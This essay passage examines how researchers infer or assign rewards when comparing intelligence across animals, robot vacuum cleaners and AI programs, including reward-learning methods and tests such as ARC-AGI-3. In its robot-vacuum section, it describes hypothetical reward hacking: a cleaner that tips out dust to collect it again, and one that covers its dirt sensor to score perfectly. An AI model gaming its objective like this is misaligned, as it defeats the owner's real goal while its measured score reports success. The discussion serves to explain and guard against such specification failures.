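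These advantages also make the results narrower. A mouse in a labyrinth with one water port and one way home has very few things to want, and the researcher has usually chosen which of them the model can represent. Yamaguchi and colleagues had good reasons to describe a worm's situation by temperature, but their model couldn't have shown it if the worm had been following a smell. A reward for water fitted in a maze might not predict much about how a mouse behaves in a barn with cats, grain and other mice.

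### Scoring the animals

None of these researchers used a fitted reward to score an animal's intelligence. Most wanted to describe behaviour or find out what brain activity represents. They could easily calculate a score, for example by comparing the reward a mouse collects with the most it could have collected, as we did for the cat.

The score would be hard to interpret. The models of the labyrinth mice use softmax choice, so a mouse whose moves are more random gets a lower score. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the mice with plenty of water behaved more randomly because they weren't motivated to look for it. These mice could therefore score lower than the thirsty ones, although the experimenters had changed their thirst, not their intelligence. We could avoid this by adding rewards to the model until it explained almost every move, but then every mouse would score close to 100%.

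Researchers can compare animals more convincingly when they already know what counts as success. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, mice and humans had to work out when a source had run dry and move to another. Both learned a strategy consistent with the best possible inference, but humans learned it more than ten times faster. The researchers didn't need to fit a reward to either species to find this difference.

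## What would count as the reward of a domestic robot?

Even though somebody built a robot vacuum cleaner and can tell us what it is for, its "reward" could mean three things. Its *programmed objective* is the number, if any, that its software calculates and is designed to increase. Its *intended objective* is whatever the owner bought it for, such as a clean floor. Its *fitted objective* is the reward an observer would infer from its movements, using the methods we tried on the cat. We can find only the programmed objective by reading the code, and some robot vacuum cleaners don't have one.

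### A cleaner that contains no reward

*Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot* (Jones and Mass, 2007), a patent held by the robot maker iRobot, describes a machine that covers an area by switching between a few ways of moving. It follows the edges of obstacles, bounces off things in random directions, and sometimes spirals over one spot. A robot can do all this without calculating how well it is cleaning.

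*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes an even simpler cleaning robot, which lives in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt, and otherwise it moves to the other square. This rule contains no reward, but we can fit one to it. Suppose the robot gets a point for every clean square at each of 1,000 steps, and clean squares stay clean. If the robot isn't told in advance where the dirt is, no other robot would have a higher expected score, so a reward for clean squares fits its behaviour perfectly.

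The fit gets worse if the robot loses a point for each move. When both squares start dirty, the robot cleans them in three steps and then drives back and forth for the other 997. It earns 1,998 points for clean squares and loses 998 for moving, which leaves 1,000. A robot that stopped once both squares were clean would score 1,997. The first robot keeps driving because its programmer didn't write a rule for stopping, but an observer might conclude that it likes driving, or that it wants to save energy and does it badly.

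We can also test the fitted reward in a new environment, as we did by jamming the cat's door. If we add a dirty square, C, to the right of B, a robot built to maximise clean squares would explore and find it. But a robot whose rule is to go right from A and left from B would never reach C, so the reward that fitted its behaviour perfectly in the old environment gives a wrong prediction in the new one.

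More recent robots are harder to classify. iRobot says that its mapping models use a camera to recognise landmarks, store a map of the home and work out the most efficient way to clean it. The robot presumably has to compare routes by a measure such as time or distance. That would be a programmed objective, but a short route is only a small part of what the owner wants.

### Dirt by the gram

Even the objective a designer writes into the program may not be the one the owner has in mind. Russell and Norvig (1995) warn in *Artificial Intelligence* that if you measure a cleaner's success by the dirt it picks up, a clever one will bring in a load of dirt every morning and quickly clean it up. In the later *Intelligent Agents* version, the cleaner dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor.

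Suppose a room contains 100 g of dust, which takes ten minutes to collect, and the robot works for 100 minutes. Its program awards one point per gram.

| What the robot does | Points (grams collected) | Minutes with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the room once and stops | 100 | 90 |
| Tips the dust out and starts again, for ten collections in all | 1,000 | 0 |

The second robot is ten times as successful by the programmed objective but useless to its owner. A measure like Legg and Hutter's scores agents on the reward they actually receive, so it would use the programmed objective and rate the second robot higher. That seems fair to me as a score for the robot, because the mistake was the designer's. But we can't determine which reward to use just by reading the code. We still have to decide whether to measure how well the robot pursues its objective or how well it does the job.

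An observer couldn't always tell by watching whether the robot's objective is to collect dust or to keep the floor clean. If the robot can't open its own dustbin, both objectives require the same movements. The difference shows only when a new model can empty itself.

*Intelligent Agents* recommends giving points for clean squares at each step, perhaps with a penalty for noise and electricity. The general advice is to reward the result you want rather than the behaviour you expect to produce it. This removes the incentive to tip out dust. But a robot that keeps half the floor clean all day gets the same average as one that keeps the whole floor clean for half the day, and an owner expecting guests at six would care about the difference. Russell and Norvig also point out that dirt on the floor is harder to measure than dirt in the bin. A robot that calculates its points from its own dirt sensor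 could get a perfect score by covering the sensor.

### The owner's reward comes back

Pierre suggested a more ambitious goal for a domestic robot, to maximise the help it gives him. This single goal would cover the guests, the noise and the dustbin. But helping someone means giving them more of what they want, so a robot can't calculate how much it is helping Pierre without an estimate of his reward. He had just asked whether his reward was money, pleasure, children or good food, and hadn't found an answer.

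Researchers have tried to build robots that learn their reward instead of starting with it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes help as a two-player game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of possible rewards and narrows it down by watching what the person does. A robot that simply copied its owner's reward from her behaviour would try to get itself a cup of coffee in the morning. The game avoids this mistake because the robot is rewarded when she gets her coffee.

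The game also changes how the person should behave. In one example, a woman makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51.

| She makes | Value of her items | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
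| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If she were alone, she would make two staples, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she does. But making two staples would lead the robot to think that she cares much more about staples than she actually does. If she instead gives up 0.02 of value on her own items, she gains 4.10 on the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in simulations of a robot learning to navigate a grid. A simulated person who went straight to the best spot and stayed there taught the robot little beyond that spot's location, while one who also visited another good spot taught it much more. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, demonstrations designed to teach beat ordinary ones on every measure. People who know that a robot is learning from them may therefore reveal more about their reward, but they also behave differently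 than they would unobserved, and researchers trying to infer the reward have to allow for that.

The method requires the person to know her own reward, and the reward to stay the same while the robot learns. We have already seen reasons to doubt both. The robot also needs an assumption about how her actions follow from her reward, which caused so much trouble in the example of Tom's tea. Finally, the game includes only one person, while a vacuum cleaner may have to serve a father who wants the floor done at seven in the morning and a teenager who wants to sleep.

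### Treating the written reward as a clue

A year later, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a way to learn from a designer's mistakes. A designer usually has particular situations in mind and writes a reward that works well in those. The robot should therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and ask which intentions would have led a sensible designer to write it. In their model, the probability of writing a given reward is proportional to

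e^(β × U),

where U is how much the designer would truly value the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment (the situations the designer had in mind), and β is how good we assume the designer is at writing rewards.

Suppose the designer of our vacuum cleaner tests it only on dry floors and writes a reward that doesn't mention puddles. Later, the robot comes across a puddle of cat vomit in the hall, and driving through it would save battery worth one point. The designer may not care about puddles, or he may value driving through one at −50 and have forgotten to include it. In either case he would have been equally happy with the robot's behaviour on dry floors, so the written reward gives no evidence about which is true. A robot that takes its reward literally drives through. A robot that assigns equal probability to the two possibilities goes round, because driving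 through would score either +1 or −49, an average of −24.

If the robot assigned only a 1% probability to the designer minding, the average would be +0.5 and it would drive through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robots plan for the worst of the plausible rewards instead of the average. They tested this in simulation. The designer's map had only dirt, grass and a target, while about 5% of the new map was lava, which the written reward didn't penalise. Robots that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, and the cautious ones did so less often. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer's reward depended on first sorting the terrain into the designer's categories. The literal robots sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious ones faced a harder inference, because they had to find a reward that matched behaviour planned on the sorted terrain and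 also work out how uncertain to be about it.

The same reasoning could stop our robot from tipping out its dust. If the test model couldn't open its bin, it would have satisfied both a designer who wanted a clean floor and one who wanted grams of dust, so the new model should not assume that grams of dust are the goal. But a robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a pot of gold, and a vacuum cleaner might avoid a new rug. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer more questions, which is probably right, although having to answer many questions may make the robot less useful to its owner.

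Both methods are early proposals tested in small simulations. Researchers working with real machines have since mostly learned rewards for single tasks. Rawat and Rust, citing a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, observe that nobody knows what reward to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported training robots to fold laundry in homes and make espresso, among other tasks. People judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and operators stepped in to correct mistakes. The training program turned the judgements into a reward that penalises failure and subtracts a point for every step until the task is done. The company said that on some of the hardest tasks, the robots came to finish more than twice as many jobs in the same time.

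Training robots on people's judgments of whether a chore has been done is real progress, and it avoids much of the identification problem, because someone can say whether a shirt is folded without knowing what she wants from life. But the robot learns only what counts as a folded shirt, not whether she would rather have had the shirt ironed or had the evening to herself.

### The stone and the thermostat

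So far we have compared objectives that somebody wrote or intended. With only a robot's movements to go on, we would need to know when a reward fitted to them is evidence of a goal. Pierre's stone is a good test, because it maximises reward perfectly if its reward is its own age. Legg's reply that reward comes from the environment protects his measure, but it doesn't explain why an observer would be wrong to say that the stone wants to grow old.

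The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we should attribute goals to something when doing so helps us predict it. He distinguished the *physical stance*, in which we predict an object from the laws of physics and what it is made of, from the *intentional stance*, in which we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so the physical stance works better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. A program that plays the board game Go may just react to each position, but "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its millions of internal numbers.

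Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by rules that link what it senses to what it does, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal. An observer starts by giving each description a probability of one half, works out how likely the observed movements are under each, and updates using Bayes' rule. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move based on its last move and what is in front of it, while an agent tries to reach one of the balloons. Both can make mistakes, and the observer doesn't know how often.

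We can apply their formulas to a small case. Suppose a vacuum cleaner drives ten steps down an empty corridor to its charging dock, and the other three places that could be its goal are behind it.

- As an agent, it has a one in four chance of wanting the dock. If every rate of mistakes is equally likely beforehand, the chance of ten right moves out of ten is 1/11. The probability of the whole path is therefore about 1/44.
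- As a device, it has met the same situation ten times and made the same one of four possible moves. If every set of chances for the four moves is equally likely beforehand, the probability is 6/(11 × 12 × 13), or 1/286.

The probability that the robot is an agent is (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), or about 87%. But a robot that only bounces off walls would have taken the same path so far, because the path hasn't reached a wall yet. The probability also depends on how many goals we consider. With 100 possible destinations instead of four, the 1/44 becomes 1/1,100 and the probability falls to 21%.

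Longer and more complicated paths give clearer results. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the path was about 940 times more likely for an agent than for a device, which makes the probability of an agent about 99.9%. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple rule would hardly ever have got it there. When it ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the test classified it as a device with near certainty. A rule about when to turn already explains the turns at walls, so saying that the triangle wants to avoid walls adds nothing. The test would probably also classify the oldest kind of robot vacuum cleaner as a device.

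Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative because the probability depends on the observer's assumptions as well as the system. I think the corridor shows how strongly the probability can depend on those assumptions when there isn't much to observe.

### How much does a goal help us predict?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how strong the evidence is that a system has a particular goal. It compares a prediction that assumes the system acts at random with one that assumes softmax choice for that goal, at whatever precision predicts best. The score is how much higher the average log probability of the system's actual behaviour is under the second prediction than under the first.

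Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Predicting at random gives each move a probability of one half, and the logarithm of that is −0.69. The best softmax prediction gives the cheese side 80%, and the average logarithm is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So would a mouse that always avoided it, because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. (MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make the score negative in that case.)

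MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Pierre's stone therefore scores zero for the goal of getting older, since it gets older whatever happens and assuming that it wants to doesn't help predict what it does. More generally, success counts for less when it is easy. In a test on a grid with a cliff, the researchers extended the target from one square to four. The simulated agent's score for reaching the target fell, although it was still doing as well as possible. The agent kept heading for the nearest target squares, so it scored higher for the goal of reaching only those squares than for the goal the researchers had given it. The best-supported goal can therefore differ from the true one even for a perfect agent.

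A score like this also depends on what kinds of goal we allow. Any predictable system gets the maximum if its goal can be to perform its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend goals about states of the world. Their measure describes behaviour in one environment and requires trying other ways of behaving there, so a recording isn't enough. They suggest that a true goal might keep predicting behaviour after the environment changes. The two-square cleaner would fail that test once we added square C.

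### Are goals too cheap?

Critics can object that, on Dennett's view, almost anything has goals. A cleaning robot that sucks up dirt whenever it finds some is easier to predict if we say that it wants clean squares, even though we have read its program and know that nothing in it represents a clean square. If prediction is all that matters, the robot has this goal in a world of two squares but loses it when we add more, and it is odd for a goal to depend on the size of the robot's world.

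I think Dennett has a good reply to part of this. His view gives the stone no goals and the wall-follower no useful ones, so it doesn't let us attribute goals to just anything. *Intelligent Agents* makes a similar point about pocket calculators. We could describe a calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when somebody enters 2 + 2, but this wouldn't help us understand it. "It wants clean squares" may be a useful summary of the cleaner's behaviour in one flat and a bad one in another. Many descriptions of people also fit only some situations.

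A harder objection to answer is that the same behaviour fits many goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs to cheese wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals predict the same run. Swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse first would rule out some goals, but there is always a more specific one to consider. They conclude that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score describes how well a system fits the model we chose for it. In one of their examples, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, and whether we can say that the mouse wants to reach the black hole depends on how we describe its options.

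Their conclusion seems too strong if the question is whether assuming a goal helps predict behaviour at all. Once the environment and candidate goals are fixed, anyone who does MacDermott and colleagues' calculation for the mouse will get 0.19. But their conclusion is persuasive if the question is which goal a system has. Good predictions show that a vacuum cleaner acts as if it wanted a clean floor, but not that it would act differently if it wanted a full dustbin or a low reading on its dirt sensor.

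We can identify the reward of an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner by reading its program. This is much harder when a robot's behaviour comes from a trained neural network, because the training objective need not appear anywhere in the finished network. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from the networks' internal numbers which task each had learned. These programs did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large networks, since a better method might have found the difference. But if researchers can't yet identify the task from the internal numbers of such small networks, having a robot's complete design doesn't guarantee that we can find its goal.

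## Can a test avoid the problem by supplying the reward itself?

A tester can give a crow, a child and a computer program the same task with the same scoring. The crow might get a mealworm where the child gets a gold star and the program gets the number 1. If each tries to collect as much of this assigned reward as possible, the tester can compare their totals even without being able to identify their other goals.

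Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, call the way a tester presents a task its *interface*. The task must be the same for everyone, but the interface should suit the individual without adding or hiding information about the task. In one of their examples, an exercise appears as a string of characters and as a picture with coloured squares. Both contain the same information, but people would score much better with the picture. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore want testers to try many interfaces and keep the subject's best result. A low score can't prove that the subject lacks the ability, because there may always be a better interface that nobody has tried.

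The reward is part of the interface too. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that researchers often ask zoo and aquarium staff which rewards would suit each animal. So the tester needs to know something about what the subject wants, but one reward that it will work for would be enough.

### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already designed a test for people, animals and machines. They called it an *anytime* test because the tester can stop it at any time and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. It adapts the universal intelligence measure by replacing the infinite set of environments with a finite sample and limiting the subject's time in each.

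The anytime test doesn't use Legg and Hutter's rule that the total reward in an environment can't exceed 1. Under that rule, most of the reward tends to come early, while the subject is still working out what to do. In the anytime test, each reward is between −1 and +1, and the score is the average reward per step.

The environments must also meet two conditions. They must be *reward-sensitive*, meaning that the subject's later choices can always change how much reward it gets, whatever it has done so far. Otherwise the tester could waste time watching a subject that had made one bad move and could no longer affect its score. They must also be *balanced*, meaning that a subject acting at random can expect an average reward of zero in the long run. If every reward were positive, a program that pressed buttons at random could collect a large total just by pressing them quickly. Because a score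 of zero represents chance performance in every balanced environment, the tester can sensibly average results across them.

One of their examples has three buttons, each under its own cell. In every round, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of the cells. Pressing the button under the white ball earns +1, under the black ball −1, and under the empty cell 0. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and in each of the others a quarter of the time. The black ball is never in the first cell, and is equally likely to be in the second or the third.

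| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Press the button under the white ball | 1 |
| Always press the first button | 0.5 |
| Always press the second button | −0.25 |
| Always press the third button | −0.25 |
| Press at random | 0 |

The rewards used to calculate a subject's score don't have to match what it physically receives. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest that an ape could get nothing for a reward below −1/3, one piece of fruit for a reward between −1/3 and 1/3, and two pieces for anything higher. This avoids punishing the ape, but an ape that earns −0.3 on every step gets as much fruit as one that earns 0.3, so it has no reason to raise its reward from −0.3 to 0.3.

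The test adjusts its difficulty after each environment, changing the complexity of the next one by a proportion equal to half the average reward. An average of 0.8 raises complexity by 40%, and an average of −0.4 lowers it by 20%. The time allowed starts at a microsecond and grows by half with every new environment, because the tester may not know how fast the subject is.

At that rate, a twenty-minute test would include about 50 environments, but the first 35 would last less than a second each. A person could do almost nothing in those, so she would score about zero in them and her average would fall. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts steps instead of seconds. A tester who has some idea of the subject's speed can start with longer times.

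### Twenty people against a simple program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test, which did not adapt to the subject, to 20 doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. They compared them with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning program that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and updates it as it goes.

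Each subject played in seven environments of three to nine cells connected by possible moves. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved among the cells, repeating the same fixed pattern of actions. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. The subjects could see both characters but had to work out which was which. They had 20 moves in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest, for a total of 350 across all seven, which the researchers expected to take a person about 20 minutes.

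Q-learning received its rewards as numbers. People saw an upward arrow in a green circle for a positive reward, a downward arrow in a red circle for a negative one, and a small square in a grey circle for zero. The researchers used neutral symbols for Good and Evil because people would have known to avoid a skull and crossbones.

People earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). The sample was small, and the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.07 on the difference, so people could have been slightly better or slightly worse than Q-learning. Both did worse when the pattern of Good and Evil was more complex, and the effect was stronger for Q-learning.

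Q-learning had an advantage because the researchers had tuned its settings for this kind of environment. They had tried 400 combinations, each in 1,000 practice sessions. The discount factor they chose was only 0.35, so a reward three steps away counted for about 4% of an immediate one. They didn't choose a discount factor for the people, but people could carry over what they had learned from one environment to the next, which Q-learning couldn't.

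Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, let alone as intelligent as a university lecturer. They said the test was probably not general enough. They mainly blamed how environments were chosen, which favoured very simple patterns and left no room for rich interaction. They wanted environments that reward social skills and building on earlier knowledge. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later added that the test had not adapted to its subjects. In their view, it may well have been universal, in that anyone could take it, but it didn't measure intelligence properly.

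The result could also partly reflect how much people cared about green arrows. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't mention paying participants, who may have lost interest over 350 moves. But academics who volunteer for a colleague's experiment probably do try, and the patterns were simple enough to explain why a simple program did about as well as they did.

### Subjects who ignore the reward

In a balanced environment, random behaviour earns no reward on average, but other behaviour that ignores the reward can still earn some. In the game with the two balls, a robot that always presses the first button earns 0.5 without paying attention to the balls or the rewards.

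Legg and Veness's test also runs every environment with its rewards flipped, so such a robot scores zero on average. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, by Alexander and Hutter, shows how to get the same result for universal intelligence. The robot's gains and losses cancel out if each environment has the same weight as its flipped version, which requires the shortest programs for the two environments to be equally long. Alexander and Hutter guarantee this by modifying a reference computer so that every program starts with a keyword that sets whether the rewards are flipped.

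This is a useful safeguard because nobody can get a good score by luck across the whole set of environments. But most people who don't fully adopt a reward still pay some attention to it. Suppose Clara averages 0.4 when she tries, but gets bored and moves at random in half of the environments. She scores 0.2 overall, the same as Dan, who tries throughout but is half as good. The tester can't tell Clara from Dan by their overall scores, just as we couldn't tell from Tom's drinks whether he chose badly or barely cared.

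### Paying people to try harder

If people don't try their best on ordinary intelligence tests, paying them for correct answers should raise their scores. In 2011, the psychologist Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined earlier experiments in which researchers offered some test-takers a reward such as money or sweets. The experiments included 46 samples and about 2,000 people. The rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, which is nearly 10 points on an IQ test with the usual standard deviation of 15. The gain was about 14 points for people who started with below-average scores and about 4 points for the rest.

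Duckworth and colleagues also had observers watch videos of 251 boys taking an IQ test and rate how hard each one tried. The boys' IQ scores predicted how well they did later in life, but differences in effort explained part of this link. Some of what looks like the effect of intelligence may therefore come from being willing to work hard on a dull task for a stranger.

Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac challenged the size of the effect in 2022. Payment had no significant effect in any of their three randomised experiments, which included 1,201 adults in total. Together, the results suggested a gain of about 2.5 points, a quarter of the earlier estimate, and larger payments didn't produce larger gains. In other studies, they found that people who reported more effort scored higher. But someone who finds the questions easy may also feel more motivated, so this doesn't show that effort caused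 the higher scores.

Both sets of results may be right, because they come from different people. Bates and Gignac studied healthy adult volunteers, most of whom were probably already trying. Many of the earlier experiments involved children, who often have less choice about taking a test. It therefore seems fairly safe to assume that willing adults adopt the assigned reward, but much less safe to assume that a bored twelve-year-old does. Someone comparing their scores could mistake the child's boredom for low intelligence.

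Larger rewards don't always improve performance. In 2009, Dan Ariely and colleagues reported an experiment in rural India in which people played games of memory, concentration and creativity for small, medium or very large bonuses. Those offered the largest bonuses, worth several months of ordinary spending, generally did worst. They presumably wanted the money badly, so a low score can come from wanting a reward too much as well as too little.

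### Hungry animals

Animals can't promise to do their best, so researchers usually make them hungry and reward them with food. But the value of food changes as the animal eats. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the fourth pellet was already a punishment for the hungry rat. A tester who gives one point per pellet would give the rat a lower score for stopping after three, even though stopping was best for it.

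Equating hunger across species is harder still. A day without food would kill many shrews but hardly matters to a python. In the 1960s, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed testing each species at many levels of hunger and with many sizes of reward, instead of trying to make different species equally hungry. If a fish does worse than a rat at every level, hunger is unlikely to be the reason. This method is good, but it takes a lot of work, and researchers may still have missed a reward that the fish would have liked better.

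Two decades later, Euan Macphail argued that nobody had demonstrated a difference in intelligence between any two vertebrate species other than humans. He thought that whenever one species did better than another, the cause could be a difference in senses, movement or motivation. Most researchers didn't accept this conclusion, but it is hard to refute with a single kind of test. Legg and Hutter cite Macphail when they warn that people may design animal tests around human motives as well as human senses.

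A hungry animal that knows how to earn food may still do something else. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, described several cases in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). They taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a box for food. The raccoon was slow to let go of a single coin, and when it had two, it rubbed them together for minutes at a time and dipped them into the box without dropping them. Raccoons handle crayfish in much the same way before eating them. The habit got worse with time, even though it delayed the food.

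The Brelands also trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank". The pigs worked quickly at first, but after some weeks they began to drop the coins and push them around with their snouts. One pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. The Brelands suspected the pigs weren't hungry enough, but making them much hungrier didn't help.

A test that scored these animals by food would rate them as poor learners, although they had already learned what to do. Perhaps the raccoon enjoyed rubbing coins more than eating, or perhaps it wanted the food but couldn't stop rubbing. We can't tell which from its behaviour, so we still don't know the raccoon's own reward, even though the experimenters chose food as the reward for the task.

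How the tester shows the reward can also change the result. In 1995, Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson offered chimpanzees two dishes of sweets and gave them whichever dish they did *not* point to. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount and getting the smaller one. When the researchers showed numerals instead of sweets, a chimpanzee that had learned numerals began to point to the smaller number. The task and the reward were the same, so the earlier failures came from seeing the sweets rather than from misunderstanding the rule.

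### Not knowing what the task is

Legg and Hutter point out that a test using rewards mixes up two abilities, working out what the task is and solving it. An experiment that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930 shows how misleading this can be. They put hungry rats in a maze once a day. Rats that found food at the end made fewer and fewer wrong turns, while rats that found nothing kept making many. On the eleventh day, the researchers put food at the end for some of the second group. By the next day, these rats made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food all along.

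So the rats had been learning the layout for ten days without showing it. During that time, they had no reason to hurry to the end of the maze, and someone judging what they knew by their wrong turns would have badly underestimated it.

A tester can separate the two abilities by first training all subjects on an easy version of the task until they clearly know how to earn the reward. But an animal that needs 1,000 trials to learn what a lever does may be less intelligent than one that needs ten, and this training removes that difference from the score. The tester can explain the goal to people, but this gives them a large advantage over animals, which is unfair unless the test is meant to measure the ability to follow an explanation.

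### Looking for fruit in a virtual arena

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 programs from a 2019 competition. The tasks came from research on animals and included mazes, hidden food and tools. In each, the player moved around a virtual arena collecting coloured balls, which the researchers called fruit. Green and yellow fruit added points, but touching a red fruit or a red patch of floor ended the attempt in failure. The score also fell steadily over time to encourage players to hurry.

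The researchers recruited families through social media and paid £5 for their time, however well the child did. The children watched a two-minute video about the rules and could practise as often as they liked. They had twice as long as the programs for each task, because people react more slowly. The programs' developers knew which objects might appear but didn't see the test tasks in advance.

Across 40 tasks, the children earned an average of 61% of the available points, and the programs earned 34%. The two groups did about equally well at finding food in the open and choosing between simple options, but the children were better at everything harder, such as going round obstacles or remembering where a fruit had disappeared. The programs date from 2019, so we can infer little about current machines from this result.

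The researchers excluded any player who failed too many of the four easiest tasks, which removed 7 of 59 children and 24 of 54 programs. The exclusion was sensible, because some children had technical problems and a program that can't reach a fruit makes a poor comparison. But it also removed players who may not have been trying to get the fruit. The published averages therefore describe only players who showed at the start that they could and would pursue the goal.

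Some of the remaining players may have wanted something slightly different from points. In one task, a green fruit rolled down a ramp, followed by two yellow ones. Taking the green fruit ended the task, so a player had to take the yellow ones first to get the most points. The average child did badly. The children may have been impatient or misunderstood the rule. But since they would get their £5 either way, they may also have been happy to finish that level and see the next one.

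The reward that shaped a program's behaviour could also differ from the reward in the test. The developers of Trrrrr, the program that won the competition, had trained it with an extra reward for moving vertically, so it looked for ramps. This helped in tasks where the food was at the top of a ramp, but could have wasted time in other tasks.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests machine reasoning, released a set of video games called ARC-AGI-3. Players see a grid of coloured squares and a few possible actions, but nobody tells them what the actions do or how to win. They have to work this out by experimenting, and they know they were right when they reach the next level. The designers thus deliberately made the need to discover the task part of the test, whereas Legg and Hutter treat it as a complication.

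To check that people could do this, the foundation recruited members of the public with no training in the games. It paid them a fee for attending a session and $5 for each game they completed. People solved every game in the final set, though perhaps no one person solved them all. The payment makes these players more likely than those in the Animal-AI study to have cared about winning.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Under the scoring rules published at launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best first-time human player. The foundation divided that person's number of actions by the machine's and squared the result. If the person needed 20 actions and the machine needed 40, the machine got a quarter of the credit for the level. If the machine needed 200 actions, it got 1%. Later levels counted more than earlier ones.

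This is a strict way to score the machines, and it rewards them for using few moves, which the human players weren't paid to do. The players got $5 for finishing a game, whether they took 100 moves or 500, so a curious player could press things just to see what happened. The foundation compares machines with the second-best player, which excludes most of those exploratory moves but makes an unusually efficient person the standard.

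Machines have improved quickly. The April 2026 revision of the foundation's paper lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the best-scoring leading model at launch, with 0.50%. The foundation reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in September.

The difference between Astra's two scores comes from the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and manages its memory. The lower score comes from a standard harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher one comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's memory.

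Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's rule is to use the best interface for each subject, which would favour the 99.9% score as long as the harness reveals nothing about the games. But a person playing ARC-AGI-3 uses her own memory, and it isn't obvious whether a model's memory system is part of the interface or part of the player. If it is part of the player, the two scores belong to two different players. Using the standard harness, as the foundation does, is reasonable for ranking models, although the scores may underestimate what a particular model can do.

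Motivation is less of a problem with these models than with children or raccoons, because developers have trained the models to attempt the tasks they get. A model still has to identify the goal of each game. One that spends 200 moves pursuing the wrong goal gets the same low score as one that identifies the right goal but can't reach it.

### When the assigned reward isn't what the subject wants

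Someone who wants the opposite of the assigned reward could get a negative score by being clever. Alexander and Hutter compare this to getting every answer wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting every answer right. They suggest ignoring the minus sign if we want to measure how well a subject can push the reward to either extreme, and keeping it if we want to measure performance. Both versions seem legitimate, but removing the minus sign helps only a subject whose goal is the exact reverse of the tester's, so the woman who pressed keys to make a pretty pattern would still get zero.

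A high score is therefore much stronger evidence than a low one. Somebody is very unlikely to do well in many varied environments without both caring about the reward and knowing how to get it. A low score could mean that the subject lacked the ability, didn't want the reward, hadn't discovered the task or had a bad interface. Testers can narrow this down by changing the stakes. If Clara's score doubles when they offer her £20, her first score partly reflected a lack of interest. If it stays the same at £5, £20 and £50, lack of interest is a less likely explanation, although she may be too rich to care about any of these sums.

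When the subject doesn't know what the tester wants, or the tester doesn't know what the subject wants, there may be no reward to vary. For a completely unfamiliar creature, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest learning its goals before the test by watching its habits, interacting with it and seeing what it resists. This brings back a smaller version of the problem that assigning a reward was supposed to avoid. The tester has to find only one thing that works as a reward, not everything the creature wants.

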